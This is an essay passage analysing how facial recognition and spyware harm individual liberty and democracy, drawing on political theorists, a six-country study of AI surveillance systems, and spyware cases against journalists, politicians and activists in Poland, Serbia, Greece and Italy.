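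Facial recognition is best suited to stopping protesters beforehand. Police photograph a small early meeting, search an archive of passport or driving licence pictures for the faces, and put the people they find on a watchlist. Before the large march, they visit some of them at home or wait for a camera at the railway station to pick them out. The march is then smaller, and it may not happen at all. When a government breaks up a crowd with batons, people can photograph it, but a march that never took place leaves little to photograph. Police may have good reason to keep someone with a record of throwing petrol bombs away from a march. But the same system works just as well on someone who has only organised marches, so it matters who goes on the list and who can check it.

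### Thinking and talking unobserved

Each of the four routes has an identifiable victim. Richards looks at an earlier stage, when people form their political views. He defends "intellectual privacy", meaning protection from surveillance while people think, read and talk with those they trust. His argument has a moral premise, that free citizens should make up their own minds, and an empirical one, that surveillance pushes people towards "the mainstream and the boring." If both hold, a public under surveillance will have fewer unusual ideas to vote on, even if the vote is fair.

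The argument depends heavily on its empirical premise, which experiments and surveys have since tested with a mix of designs. Richards did not think the law should wait for perfect proof. American courts are already suspicious of rules that might deter speech, on the principle that protecting too much speech is better than protecting too little, and he would extend this caution to surveillance. He would require the state to get at least a warrant based on probable cause before reading what amounts to somebody's diary.

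Secret spyware is a problem for Richards's argument, because people who don't suspect they are being watched don't change their behaviour. He answers that large programmes eventually come to light, and that the watcher meanwhile gains power to blackmail, manipulate and prosecute selectively. This is a good answer, but it partly gives up the claim about free thought and relies instead on the power of whoever holds the information. Other scholars doubted that intellectual privacy could serve as a basis for policy at all. *Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, a reply to Richards, calls the idea "too narrow and politically fraught" and recommends limiting any technology capable of broad and indiscriminate surveillance. That rule would cover a city-wide network of face-scanning cameras, which shows where people go and with whom, but reveals what they think only indirectly.

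The philosopher Titus Stahl (2016), in *Indiscriminate mass surveillance and the public sphere*, shifts the focus from individual minds to groups. His example is TEMPORA, a British programme that tapped fibre-optic cables and stored everything passing through them for several days. He supposes that the law reliably stops the government from misusing the data. In that case nobody suffers interference, and he thinks that strong enough constitutional rights would prevent domination too. Stahl tries to explain why many people still feel that something is wrong.

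He begins by defining power as the ability to influence what people do by influencing their reasons. Many of our reasons depend on our relationships, and those depend partly on who else is present. When feminist groups met without men, women could talk about their lives in ways they otherwise would not have, even if they had no secrets to keep. A government that listens to everything joins every such conversation uninvited, and so shapes which relationships, and which reasons, citizens can have.

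Stahl then uses the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that a government's legitimacy comes from public discussion whose participants set the terms themselves. If the government has changed the terms, the discussion can no longer give it legitimacy in the same way. The public as a whole suffers this loss, because no individual has a right to decide who joins the groups she takes part in. Stahl concludes that programmes like TEMPORA are illegitimate in principle, and that targeted surveillance affecting political discussion would need stricter review even where it violated nobody's individual rights.

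Stahl's argument is weakest when the surveillance is completely secret. A group that does not know someone is listening, and never suffers for it, will deliberate exactly as it would alone. Stahl can say that the group has still lost control over who takes part, but this sounds much like Pettit's complaint about domination, applied to a group. Once people know about the surveillance, or merely suspect it, Stahl can point to a harm that neither Pettit nor Berlin describes well.

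Stahl's later article *Privacy in Public* extends the argument to activities that people mean others to see. This matters for facial recognition because a demonstrator with a placard, who can hardly complain that somebody noticed her, can still object that police use of information about her attendance makes it harder for citizens to argue freely with one another in public.

### Fewer people who can refuse

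Spying on an opposition used to take many people to follow targets, listen to recordings and knock on protesters' doors, and any of them could refuse or talk to a reporter. Several legal scholars writing for Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, worry about artificial intelligence (AI) taking over this work.

Matthew Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, recalls the night in 2024 when the South Korean president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed down. Tokson argues that an automated system would have followed its orders. He adds that pervasive cameras could give police grounds to arrest almost anybody for some offense, such as jaywalking, which would let them choose whom to arrest for political reasons.

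Alan Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, sees a danger in the opposite policy of punishing every offence. Governments have always lacked the staff to punish most minor offences, and legislators set harsh penalties on that assumption. He reports that with Project Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing video, 20 people do work that once took 2,000. Staffing also limits the use of spyware. A single phone can hold years of messages, so an agency with few people to read them has to be selective about whose phone it hacks. Software that summarises the messages would remove much of that limit.

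O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out how much the public has learned from officials who talked, including about the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. But a government would build its AI systems to keep secrets. The three also worry that if a government sent an AI agent to hack a rival politician, nobody could trace the agent back to that government.

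They concede that an obedient administration might be more democratic in one respect, because voters elect the president but not the civil servants who obstruct him. This seems right, and it narrows the argument. Officials who quietly block a lawful policy are not obviously defending self-government, but those who refuse to spy on the opposition, or tell a newspaper that others are doing so, are protecting voters' chance to choose a different president.

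Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, describes a slower kind of damage in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (Schneier on Security, July 2026). His examples are same-sex relationships and marijuana, which were both once illegal and widely thought immoral. Many people came to accept them while they were still illegal, and the law changed only later. In his account the middle stage was essential, because people could see from those who broke the law that no great harm followed. If cameras and software had caught every offender, there would have been nobody to learn from, and the old rules might have lasted indefinitely. In Dahl's terms, the question would formally have stayed open to change, but nobody would have had a reason to raise it.

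Schneier's argument is plausible but hard to test, and perfect enforcement could also hasten a law's repeal. Many people tolerate a harsh law because it rarely affects anyone they know. If the police fined every marijuana smoker in the country in the same week, the smokers' parents might soon demand repeal. The argument is stronger for small or unpopular groups, whose punishment most voters would not mind.

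### What better accuracy changes

Early critics of facial recognition mostly complained about its mistakes, and supporters replied that the mistakes would disappear. A 2019 NIST finding, cited in CSIS's *Questions about Facial Recognition*, gives this reply some support, since differences between demographic groups were much smaller in the algorithms that were more accurate overall. If those differences and the other mistakes disappeared, the police would stop fewer innocent people in the street, which would be a real gain in liberty. But the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, holds that the technology would still be dangerous if it were perfectly accurate, because governments could use it to track people precisely, including on their way to a protest.

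A rough calculation shows that more accurate facial recognition would matter most to people who rarely march, because a weaker system already identifies nearly everyone who marches often. Suppose 10,000 people march, and the police have a picture of every face and an archive that includes everyone in the country. A system that correctly identifies 60% of them gives the police 6,000 correct names, and one that identifies 99% gives them 9,900. Under the weaker system, someone who joins one march has a 40% chance of escaping identification, but someone who joins five has only about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of escaping every time. This assumes that the chances are independent from march to march, which is wrong for someone who always wears a mask. Under the better system, the chance of escaping is already 1% at the first march.

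Even a mediocre system therefore identifies regular protesters, many of whom the police already know. Improving it mainly exposes people who come once, such as a nurse who has never protested before and is worried about her job. Large protests consist mostly of such people, so the loss to democracy could be considerable even if the police never arrest any of them.

However, more accurate facial recognition can benefit democracy as well as liberty, even if it harms democracy in other ways. When a live camera at a protest wrongly flags people from one ethnic group more often than others, taking part is riskier for them, and fixing the error makes participation more equal.

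Whether greater accuracy is good depends on what the police compare the faces with. It benefits nearly everybody in a crowd if a live camera looks only for 50 people wanted for violent crimes and deletes every other face at once, but it makes the search dangerous if officers run photographs of the crowd through a national archive. Bambauer, in *Facial Recognition as a Less Bad Option*, defends police use of the technology to identify suspects in crime footage and to find people with outstanding warrants, provided there are sensible limits. Someone who holds the democratic view can accept both uses, but will want the limits to cover whose faces the police may search for as well as how often the software may be wrong.

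### Whether every wrong becomes anti-democratic

An obvious objection to this view is that critics can describe any violation of rights as an attack on democracy. A man whom police arrest by mistake cannot attend a meeting that evening, and a plumber whose phone an official hacked may hesitate to write to his councillor. If every violation counts, calling one an attack on democracy only makes it sound more alarming.

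Dahl's account partly supports the objection, since he calls democracy "inherently also a system of rights." But he distinguishes the rights that a democratic process needs, such as the right to discuss politics, from the wider range of personal freedoms that people in democracies tend to enjoy. This suggests a stricter test, under which a use of either tool harms democracy only if it disables one of the five conditions. Hacking the editor meets this test because readers lose a source of information about a minister. Wrongly marking a shopper as a thief, as the pharmacy did, fails it, and so does taking attendance with a face scan, as the Swedish school did.

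Dahl's test for harm to democracy depends on effects, not motives. By contrast, the political scientist Steven Feldstein, whom Ogden and Hagen quote, defines digital repression as the use of technology to surveil, coerce or manipulate people in order to deter activities or beliefs that challenge the state. Suppose police put face-scanning cameras in a city's main square, where every protest begins, to catch pickpockets. This is not digital repression under Feldstein's definition, because the police are not trying to deter dissent. But if the cameras keep people away from protests, they still harm democracy under Dahl's test.

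"Disables" is a strong word, though, and Dahl's conditions can be met to varying degrees. He says no state has ever fully met them. Frightening one letter-writer reduces participation slightly and frightening a thousand reduces it a good deal, but there is no obvious number at which the condition fails. A sensible version of the test would be whether a use leaves some citizens with clearly less chance than others to speak, learn, organise or set the agenda. Judges and journalists would still disagree about particular cases, but they would have to say which condition had suffered and for whom.

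A drawback of the stricter test is that those who adopt it can no longer object to the hacking of the plumber on democratic grounds, and have to rely on the liberty view to explain what was wrong with it.

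## Two views that reject the sorting

The plumber could object that he is as much a citizen as the editor is. If an official can read his messages whenever he likes, the two men are no longer equals, and a democracy is supposed to be a government of equals. People who argue this way think hacking the plumber already damages democracy, and that sorting the harms hides the damage. Others reject the sorting because they think police who search a suspect's phone under a warrant do neither kind of harm, and that all that matters about either tool is whether somebody has misused it.

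### Rights and self-rule as one

The most careful defence of the first view comes from Jürgen Habermas, on whose theory of public discussion Stahl relied. His essay on the link between the rule of law and democracy, published in Catalan as *Sobre el nexe intern entre Estat de dret i democràcia* (1997), starts from a difficulty with modern law. Laws bind people by force, yet legislators can change any of them, including the constitution. People once believed that written law rested on a higher law from God or nature, but citizens who disagree about religion and morality no longer share that belief, so the law needs another source of legitimacy. Habermas finds it in the people who live under the law, who must be able to see themselves as its authors. He holds that a rule is legitimate only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion.

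Habermas argues that citizens cannot make law together unless the law already treats each of them as a person with rights, and that they cannot argue or vote independently unless those rights give them a secure private life. They also cannot fairly decide what their private rights include unless they have the political power to decide it together. He concludes that private and public autonomy presuppose each other and that neither comes first. On this view, rights are not an outside limit on the people's will, and a legislature may not discard them when they stop being useful.

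The second direction is less obvious. Baynes (2026), in *Habermas's Case for Democracy*, explains that private rights have little definite content until people argue about them in public. Even the rule that the law must treat like cases alike leaves open which cases are alike. For example, no traditional right settles whether a police facial recognition search of every passport photograph is more like leafing through an album or like taking the whole country's fingerprints. Citizens have to decide, and they cannot do so if the police buy the system in secret. On this account, secrecy damages the private right as well as the public debate, because nobody has yet worked out what the right protects.

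Baynes adds that Habermas understood private autonomy partly as a right to say no, which frees people from having to justify themselves to others. A woman who reads about a religion she may never join owes nobody an explanation, but an official who monitors her reading through her phone could demand one.

Habermas still distinguishes private rights from self-rule, though. He accepts that private rights have a value of their own, beyond what they contribute to democratic decisions, and that the rule of law can exist without democracy. He denies only that a state with the rule of law but no democracy could be justified. Although private rights and self-rule depend on each other, we still need to know which of them a technology has harmed.

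### Elected governments that ignore rights

Other writers put more weight on how often liberty and democracy exist without each other. Zakaria (1997), in *The Rise of Illiberal Democracy*, argued that people in the West overlook the difference because their own countries have had both for almost a century. He uses "constitutional liberalism" for the rule of law, the separation of powers and the basic liberties of speech, assembly, religion and property, and calls it "theoretically different and historically distinct from democracy." According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Democracies without Rights*, he counted 118 democracies among 193 countries and judged about half of the newly democratising countries illiberal, more than twice the proportion in 1990. The political scientist Yascha Mounk later contrasted democracy without rights with rights without democracy, in which courts and expert bodies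 protect individuals but voters have little say over policy.

If an elected government puts spyware on the phones of an unpopular minority and then wins an honestly counted election, Zakaria would call the country an illiberal democracy. A follower of Habermas would answer that the minority could not take part as equals, so the election fell short of self-rule. Both may be right, since Zakaria describes how governments behave and Habermas asks what would justify them. But if the follower counts every violation of rights as a defect of democracy by definition, no country could be evidence that a government can violate rights without becoming less democratic. We would then learn nothing about any particular country from the claim that rights and democracy are inseparable.

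Some critics suspect that people who draw the distinction are excusing the absence of elections. The New Republic's review of *The Future of Freedom*, Zakaria's later book, complained that he blamed democracy for ethnic violence, poverty, repression and war, and that he thought it unnecessary or even undesirable for many countries. But someone can think that rights and elections don't always occur together and still want every country to have both.

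### Six systems in six countries

Some researchers have come close to the unified view by asking which practices are authoritarian, rather than whether a country is a dictatorship. A single practice may violate rights and weaken accountability at once. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, published in June 2026 by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, takes this approach to compare six AI systems in six countries. It follows each system through ten stages: the original idea, the public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, safeguards and current state. It looks for six characteristics of authoritarianism drawn from the academic literature.

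- **Coercive capacity:** the executive monopolises force and other means of compulsion.
- **Accountability erosion:** somebody removes or weakens the checks on power.
- **Symbolic safeguards:** checks exist, but nobody enforces them in earnest.
- **Information control:** the authorities monopolise or manipulate channels of information, including through invasive monitoring.
- **Anticipatory repression:** the authorities coerce or harass people before they have done anything.
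- **Boundary control:** the authorities draw categories that shut particular groups, especially minorities, out of political life or basic rights.

Sania, Ziosi and Barez expected liberal democracies, autocracies and the regimes in between to differ significantly in the features that enable these practices. The table gives their results, with regime types from the V-Dem Institute, which rates countries' political systems.

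| System | Country and regime type | What it was for | Characteristics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States, liberal democracy | Reading licence plates for police, businesses and neighbourhoods | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, electoral democracy | Finding suspects in the street | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion |
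| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands, liberal democracy | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | Boundary control |
| Lavender | Israel, electoral democracy | Identifying alleged militants in Gaza as targets | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards, boundary control |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China, closed autocracy | Flagging residents of Xinjiang as threats | Coercive capacity, information control, anticipatory repression, boundary control |
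| Sfera | Russia, electoral autocracy | Paying by face on the Moscow metro | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, information control, anticipatory repression |

The hypothesis failed because features such as linked databases, gaps in regulation and rules that users could ignore turned up under both elected and unelected governments, in different combinations. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement and intelligence agencies, while Britain relied on a patchwork of recommendations that left police operators wide discretion. Flock Safety requires officers to record why they are searching its data, but many entries are too vague to audit. The Israeli military said that analysts checked Lavender's targets against international law, but journalists found analysts spending 20 seconds confirming that a target was male.

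The individual characteristics are not spread as evenly, however. Only the Chinese and Russian systems show information control and anticipatory repression, and only the American and Israeli ones show symbolic safeguards. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, noticed the same pattern and called the findings somewhat tentative. The two characteristics found only in China and Russia are also the most closely tied to suppressing opposition. Moscow introduced Sfera as a modern way to pay, but in 2022 police detained 141 people the system had identified as protesters. They also arrested past protesters ahead of big holidays, before anyone had planned a march.

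A blank in the table can mean that a system avoids a problem, that its victims never had the protection, or that too little is known about the system. The Xinjiang platform has a blank for accountability erosion, presumably because there was little accountability to erode or because outsiders know too little about how the platform is overseen.

Sania, Ziosi and Barez worked from public, mostly English-language sources on systems whose owners often keep the details secret, and they warn against generalising from six cases. They also chose systems that already fitted a scheme of AI-enabled authoritarianism, so the study cannot show how common such features are in democracies. The most important limit is that they looked for features that help authoritarian practices and left those that hinder them to later work. Amsterdam had outside evaluators test SlimmeCheck, learned that it was more likely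 to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch, and dropped it. None of the other five systems was dropped this way, although Israel has reportedly stopped using Lavender. If the study had also considered auditors, courts and newspapers, the difference between democracies and autocracies might have been clearer.

An earlier paper by Barez, Friend and colleagues, *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (May 2025), ties authoritarianism even more closely to individual rights. They use "AI-enabled authoritarianism" for government uses of AI that violate liberal norms, which they take from Articles 12 and 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on privacy and free expression. They decline to define authoritarianism in general or to label any country authoritarian. Their definition leaves out Article 21, which covers taking part in government and genuine elections. An automated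 search through the plumber's messages would therefore count as authoritarian even if it had no effect on politics.

This scope is sensible for a paper about surveillance, and it lets people object to what the Hungarian or Indian government does without first deciding whether the country is still a democracy. But it settles by definition the question that Habermas tried to settle by argument. It also covers only what states do to their own citizens, so it excludes a journalist hacked by a foreign agency.

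### Ranking harms under one heading

Putting all harms under one heading makes it harder to tell which are worse. Counting characteristics does not help, because the Flock cameras score three and the Xinjiang platform four, a small difference given that the platform has helped the authorities detain Uyghurs on a mass scale. Sania, Ziosi and Barez do not offer such a ranking, and say they are comparing features of design and use, not "scale, purpose, or impact."

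Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI and Democracy*, offer something closer to a method. They treat individual freedom as one of five principles of democracy, alongside fraternity, equality, the rule of law and tolerance, and they list the loss of personal autonomy first among the risks to democracy. Each case gets a primary label for its dominant risk and secondary labels for the others. Someone using the scheme could file the hacking of the editor under authoritarian control, with lost autonomy as a secondary effect, and reverse the labels for the plumber. They have not yet tested the scheme on real cases beyond two worked examples, and the labels show the type of harm but not its size. The labels also restore much of the distinction between harms to liberty and harms to democracy that the single heading removed.

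A defender of the unified view could rank harms by how many people they affect, whether anyone can undo them, and how much the victim needs the lost right to act as a citizen. Hacking the opposition campaign manager's phone is worse than hacking a plumber's by at least two of these measures. But it is worse because it harms millions of voters whose phones nobody hacked, and the sorting was meant to record that difference. So the unified view can rank harms as long as the ranking depends partly on who bears them.

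Habermas's account has one advantage over the sorting. Under Dahl's test, as the last section applied it, private wrongs become a democratic matter only when some citizens have clearly lost a chance to speak, learn or organise. On Habermas's account, a state that lets officials read anyone's phone has already changed what it means to be a citizen there, even without evidence that people have stopped writing to their councillors.

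### The case for lawful use

Police forces, governments and spyware vendors seldom discuss political philosophy, but they share the idea that the tools do no wrong in themselves. Police forces describe their watchlists of wanted people and the arrests they have made. Governments point to their warrants and to the parliaments that passed the laws. Vendors typically say that they sell only to government agencies, for use against terrorism and serious crime, and that a customer who spies on journalists has broken the terms of sale. Critics accept part of this idea. Bernard begins his account of the six systems by conceding that technologies are not usually authoritarian in themselves.

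Some cases fit this view well. If a judge lets the police read a kidnapper's phone and they find the child, it is hard to name anyone they have wronged, except perhaps other people whose messages they also read. Live facial recognition can involve even less intrusion by people. In the earlier example of a camera that scans 20,000 faces, officers look at about 29 alerts, or roughly one passer-by in 700. If the software deletes the other faces at once, no one ever examines them.

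Arrest totals are weaker evidence than police forces suggest. They don't show what people were wanted for, and ten arrests for murder would be a better argument for a camera than 300 for unpaid fines. They also don't show how many of those people detectives would have found anyway, or how many others officers stopped by mistake.

In *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, Königs (2022) finds the case against surveillance by democracies "at least not obvious." Unlike the East German secret police, democracies mostly use surveillance for purposes that seem harmless or good, such as fighting terrorism, and people look at only a tiny part of the data. Some philosophers go much further than he does. He cites one who would have the state watch every citizen everywhere and at all times, and others who would accept extensive surveillance to prevent attacks with biological or nuclear weapons.

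Philosophers disagree about whether collecting data that nobody reads reduces privacy. Some think people lose privacy when they lose control of their information, while others think they lose it only when somebody sees the information. Kevin Macnish, who holds the second view, imagines a woman who leaves her diary in a coffee shop and gets it back half an hour later from a stranger who has not opened it. She lost control of the diary, but it seems odd to say she lost her privacy. Königs avoids the dispute by calling the first kind of privacy "control privacy" and the second "access privacy", and then asks which loss matters morally.

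To consider the loss of control by itself, he imagines a state with perfect safeguards. Nobody can look at the data improperly, the state uses them only to enforce laws justly, and its checks and balances remove any risk that this will change. He thinks objecting to surveillance by such a state would be irrational. He admits he would still feel uneasy, but attributes this to experience with real systems, none of which resemble this one. He thinks control over our data matters because in the real world somebody may read or abuse them.

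Stahl made a similar assumption about TEMPORA and concluded that the public had still lost something. Which of the two is right, Stahl or Königs, depends partly on whether citizens would talk to one another differently under a system they rightly trusted completely. If they would speak as freely as before, it is hard to say what they have lost apart from control, which Königs thinks is worthless by itself.

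Königs still thinks that surveillance can harm people without being misused. Suppose that agents of perfect virtue, cut off from the rest of society, read your letters and can never tell anyone or act on them. He thinks they have harmed you, though he concedes that he is relying on intuition and cannot prove it. On this view, an operator who reads a phone through spyware does harm even with a warrant, though the warrant may justify it. A live camera that deletes unmatched faces takes control from thousands of people, but it does this kind of harm to almost none of them because a human rarely sees their data.

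AI could make this distinction less clear. Königs does not count processing by software as access, because he agrees with Macnish that such systems do not understand what they process. But if an officer can ask a program what a woman told her sister last spring and get an accurate answer, it hardly matters whether the program understood the message, because the officer now knows what she said.

### What counts as misuse

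By "misuse", police forces and vendors usually mean breaking the law or the terms of sale. Königs also counts using surveillance to enforce laws that a government has no right to enforce, and he gives three reasons to worry about this even in established democracies.

The first is that democracies decay, and the next government inherits the cameras, the licences and the stored data. He adds that an existing system makes it easier for a would-be tyrant to take over, because the list of likely opponents already exists. Someone who thinks that only misuse is harmful may therefore still oppose buying the tool, just as they might object to a loaded gun in a nursery before anyone has fired it.

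His second worry is about punishment. The philosopher David Estlund argued that a law punishing people by boiling them in oil would be illegitimate even if a parliament had passed it properly. Königs thinks that prison for nonviolent offences is also inhumane enough to make a law illegitimate, so he considers surveillance that sends drug users to prison wrong, however democratic the drug laws are. Many readers will not accept his view of prison, but if they think that some punishments are too cruel for a majority to authorise, they must also object to surveillance that helps to inflict them.

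The third worry is that existing democracies fall short of what leading theories of legitimacy demand. Pettit, for example, requires that citizens have equal shares in controlling the government, and he grants that virtually no country achieves this. Königs is right to be cautious in drawing conclusions from this shortfall, because it would cast doubt on most laws, including those against robbery, and so gives little guidance about surveillance in particular.

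Under the narrow definition, an official finding that the surveillance was lawful, such as the one in Italy about activists, settles the matter. Under Königs's definition, we still have to ask whether the law deserved to be enforced.

### Misuse that nobody sees

Under either definition, somebody has to find the misuse. Königs reports that the US Drug Enforcement Administration had access to a vast database of AT&T telephone records, and that the programme was secret until it was discovered by accident. Immigration officers ran facial recognition on millions of driving licence photographs without asking a court or the states. Barez and colleagues describe a Dutch system for scoring welfare claimants and an American one for scoring air travellers. Legislators learned about both only from leaks. Barez and colleagues conclude that such harms stay hidden until a whistleblower or a lawsuit forces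 disclosure.

A few known abuses are therefore poor evidence that abuse is rare. Suppose an agency has hacked 1,000 phones and the public knows of three abuses, a rate of 0.3%. If only one abuse in 20 comes to light, the true number is about 60, or 6%. Nobody outside the agency knows what share of abuses comes to light, so 0.3% is only a minimum.

Secrecy also distorts the evidence in the other direction. Journalists and activists who suspect spyware ask Citizen Lab or Amnesty International to examine their phones, while drug traffickers do not, so the known victims are bound to include too many journalists and too few traffickers. An agency that has foiled a bombing often cannot say so. Defenders of lawful use can fairly argue that the public sees the worst of spyware, but they cannot ask the public to trust that the unseen uses are legitimate, because the dispute is about whether the agencies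 can be trusted.

Warrants help only if the judge hears the truth, and in a secret application the judge hears only from the agency. Records of each search are also weak if officers can give reasons too vague to check, as they did in the Flock system. Barez and colleagues propose audit logs that attach a cryptographic proof to every decision the software makes, so that outsiders could verify what it did without seeing private data. Such a log could make it much harder for an agency to hide a search, but it would not reveal that an officer who typed "fraud inquiry" was looking for a reporter's source.

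Secrecy is a smaller problem for some uses of facial recognition. Passers-by can see a marked police van, someone the system wrongly flags usually finds out when an officer stops her, and an observer can stand nearby and count the stops. None of this is possible when officers search an archive of photographs at a desk, or when an agency infects a phone. So even someone who thinks only misuse is harmful has good reason to want stricter control over spyware and archive searches than over the van, because abuse of the van is much more likely to be discovered.

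## Spyware used against journalists, opposition politicians and activists

To classify a hack, investigators must prove that the phone was infected and find out who was behind it and what happened to the messages. They have established some of this in five cases, four in Europe and one at the news network Al Jazeera.

| Target | Spyware | Who is thought to have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Krzysztof Brejza, a Polish campaign manager | Pegasus | The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau, which requested the surveillance |
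| At least 14 students, activists and politicians in Serbia, and a university rector | Pegasus and NoviSpy | Police or secret service for NoviSpy, unknown for Pegasus |
| Thanasis Koukakis, a Greek journalist | Predator | Unknown |
| Activists in Italy | Paragon's software | Italian intelligence services |
| At least 45 devices at Al Jazeera | Candiru's software | Unknown |

### Poland: altered messages on television

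Brejza was running the election campaign against Law and Justice, then Poland's governing party, when Pegasus infected his phone. Citizen Lab later confirmed the infection. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau had requested the surveillance, as Rijtano (2026) reports in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, an investigation based on interviews with victims in five European countries.

Brejza said the operators took 85,000 messages covering ten years of his private and professional life, or about 23 a day. A wiretap would have recorded only his conversations while it was running, but Pegasus also gave the operators messages he had exchanged with relatives and colleagues long before he had the job.

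By his account, the operators found nothing they could use against him, so they altered some of the conversations, and national television broadcast the altered versions. The claim about the alterations is his own, and he has an obvious interest in it. If it is true, the surveillance probably served some purpose other than investigating corruption. An anti-corruption agency may honestly suspect an opposition politician, whose job should not make him immune. But an investigator would take evidence of bribery to a prosecutor, or close the case if there was none, and would have no reason to give edited messages to a television station.

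The three sorting questions have the same answers here as for any hacked campaign manager. The broadcast also harmed the viewers it misled with false messages, and no payment to Brejza could give them their choice back.

The broadcast would harm democracy even if the governing party never saw the campaign's plans. It may not have changed the result, since Law and Justice, which won the election, might well have won without any help.

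### Serbia: fourteen targets and a rector

In November 2024 a railway station canopy in Novi Sad, Serbia, collapsed and killed 15 people. Students led protests against the corruption they blamed for it, which grew into a movement against the government. In September 2026 the SHARE Foundation, a digital rights group, announced that 14 people had been targeted with spyware, including a member of parliament and a local government official. Starks (2026), in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*, reports that the group called it the largest such wave it had documented in Serbia.

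The evidence that the 14 were targeted varies in strength. The investigators began with people whom Apple had warned. Citizen Lab then confirmed that a zero-click attack had put Pegasus on one student's phone between December 2025 and January 2026, and Amnesty International found a new version of another spyware program, NoviSpy, on two devices. Those are the three confirmed infections, and for most of the 14 the public evidence shows only an attempted infection.

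The evidence of who was responsible is stronger for NoviSpy, the cruder tool, than for Pegasus. One student's phone had NoviSpy on it after the authorities took it during police questioning. The SHARE Foundation therefore suspects the police or the secret service, and Amnesty International's Security Lab also thinks the authorities infect phones while their owners are in detention. Pegasus can be installed without physical access to the phone, and investigators can rarely identify the operator. NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus, says it sells only to government intelligence and law enforcement agencies. If so, a government hacked the student, though not necessarily Serbia's. NSO also says that it stops any abuse it discovers.

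A news outlet that favours the ruling party published private messages from a student's phone, on which investigators later found NoviSpy. The outlet could have got them from somebody the student had written to, but the infection makes that less likely. If the messages did come from the police, then a state agency passed them to a friendly newsroom, as happened with Brejza's. Nobody has been able to show that this happened in the case of the Greek opposition leader whose phone the intelligence service tapped.

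Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (October 2026) concludes with high confidence that someone used Pegasus that year to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the students. The group also named Rade Bajić, who as a prosecutor had investigated official corruption in a failed Belgrade project and who received one of Apple's warnings. Citizen Lab is still investigating both cases and has not announced an infection in Bajić's.

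The SHARE Foundation noted that the attacks on the 14 came in the run-up to local elections on 29 March, which many saw as a test of the ruling Serbian Progressive Party. The timing is some evidence of a political motive, but limited, because parliamentary elections were due in October and an attack on almost any date in 2026 would have come shortly before a vote. The choice of targets is better evidence, since an ordinary criminal inquiry would be unlikely to need the phones of student protesters, opposition politicians and a university rector.

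The student whose messages appeared in the press suffered a clear harm to individual liberty. The harm to democracy in Brejza's case depends largely on someone having altered messages, but the hacking in Serbia harms democracy even if no one altered any. Whoever hacked the rector or the opposition's members could learn what the movement was planning, while the movement could not learn the government's plans in the same way. If someone also hacked the prosecutor, the harm extends to oversight, because other prosecutors may hesitate to investigate officials. A payment to Đokić would not repair these harms to democracy.

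### Greece: a watcher nobody has identified

The Greek intelligence service had the financial journalist Koukakis under surveillance in the summer of 2020, and the following year his phone was infected with Predator. Rijtano reports that a Greek court has convicted four people linked to Intellexa, the company that sold Predator. But nobody has identified the person who ordered the spying, so it remains unproven that the intelligence service was behind the infection.

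The technical side of the case is firmer. In 2025 Amnesty International obtained leaked internal files from Intellexa, the company that sells Predator. *To Catch a Predator* (Amnesty International, 2025) finds them highly consistent with its investigators' earlier findings on the spyware, including technical evidence they had never published. The files also support research by Citizen Lab and Google. Because they come from the seller, they do not depend on which victims handed over their phones, and they make it harder to argue that forensic specialists misread Predator's traces. They do not name the customer who wanted to read Koukakis's messages.

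We can classify the case without knowing who that customer was. Whether the customer had a political motive or wanted to make money from a banking story, the damage to Koukakis's work was the same, because his sources lost their protection. Readers who relied on those sources were harmed too. Koukakis waited almost five years for a ruling that acknowledged what had happened, and the ruling would not help a source who had stopped talking in the meantime.

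Not knowing who was responsible may make the harm to democracy worse. If a court had named one official and the government had dismissed him, a bank employee with information for a journalist might conclude that the danger had passed. Because that hasn't happened, she has to consider that the threat could come from the intelligence service, any ministry or anybody with a friend in one of them. This is a guess about how sources think, but it fits how people usually behave when they don't know where a risk comes from.

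### Italy: when a parliamentary committee says it was lawful

In 2025 Citizen Lab found Italian phone numbers among the targets of software made by Paragon Solutions, an Israeli company that a US investment fund later bought. The best-known Italian targets include Luca Casarini, Beppe Caccia and David Yambio, who campaign for migrants crossing the Mediterranean. Italian intelligence services had targeted the three men, and Copasir, the parliamentary committee that oversees those services, found the surveillance lawful. The activists dispute the justification and say the surveillance seriously violated their rights.

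Copasir's finding deserves some weight because opposition members sit on the committee alongside members of the governing parties, which makes a partisan cover-up less likely. But such a committee depends heavily on what the intelligence services choose to show it. It can more easily check whether the services followed the procedure than whether their suspicions were reasonable, and the activists mainly dispute the suspicions.

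Even if the finding is correct in every respect, strangers could read the three men's phones, including messages from other people. On Berlin's account, the men and their correspondents all lost some liberty, and security may or may not justify that loss. Some of those correspondents are probably migrants who could not vote for the Italian parliament that authorised the surveillance.

Republican theorists would ask whether anyone could control the intelligence services. Copasir, an elected committee, is a real control, but by the time it reported, the services had already read whatever they wanted. A republican could say at most that Copasir made their power less arbitrary.

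Even if the surveillance was legal, it may have harmed democracy, depending on why the services chose these men. If the services had evidence that the three were involved in a crime and limited the search to that crime, the case resembles the search under a warrant, and it probably did not harm Italian democracy. If the services chose the men because they oppose the government's migration policy, the finding of legality makes the harm worse, because it means that Italian law allows the state to spy on its critics.

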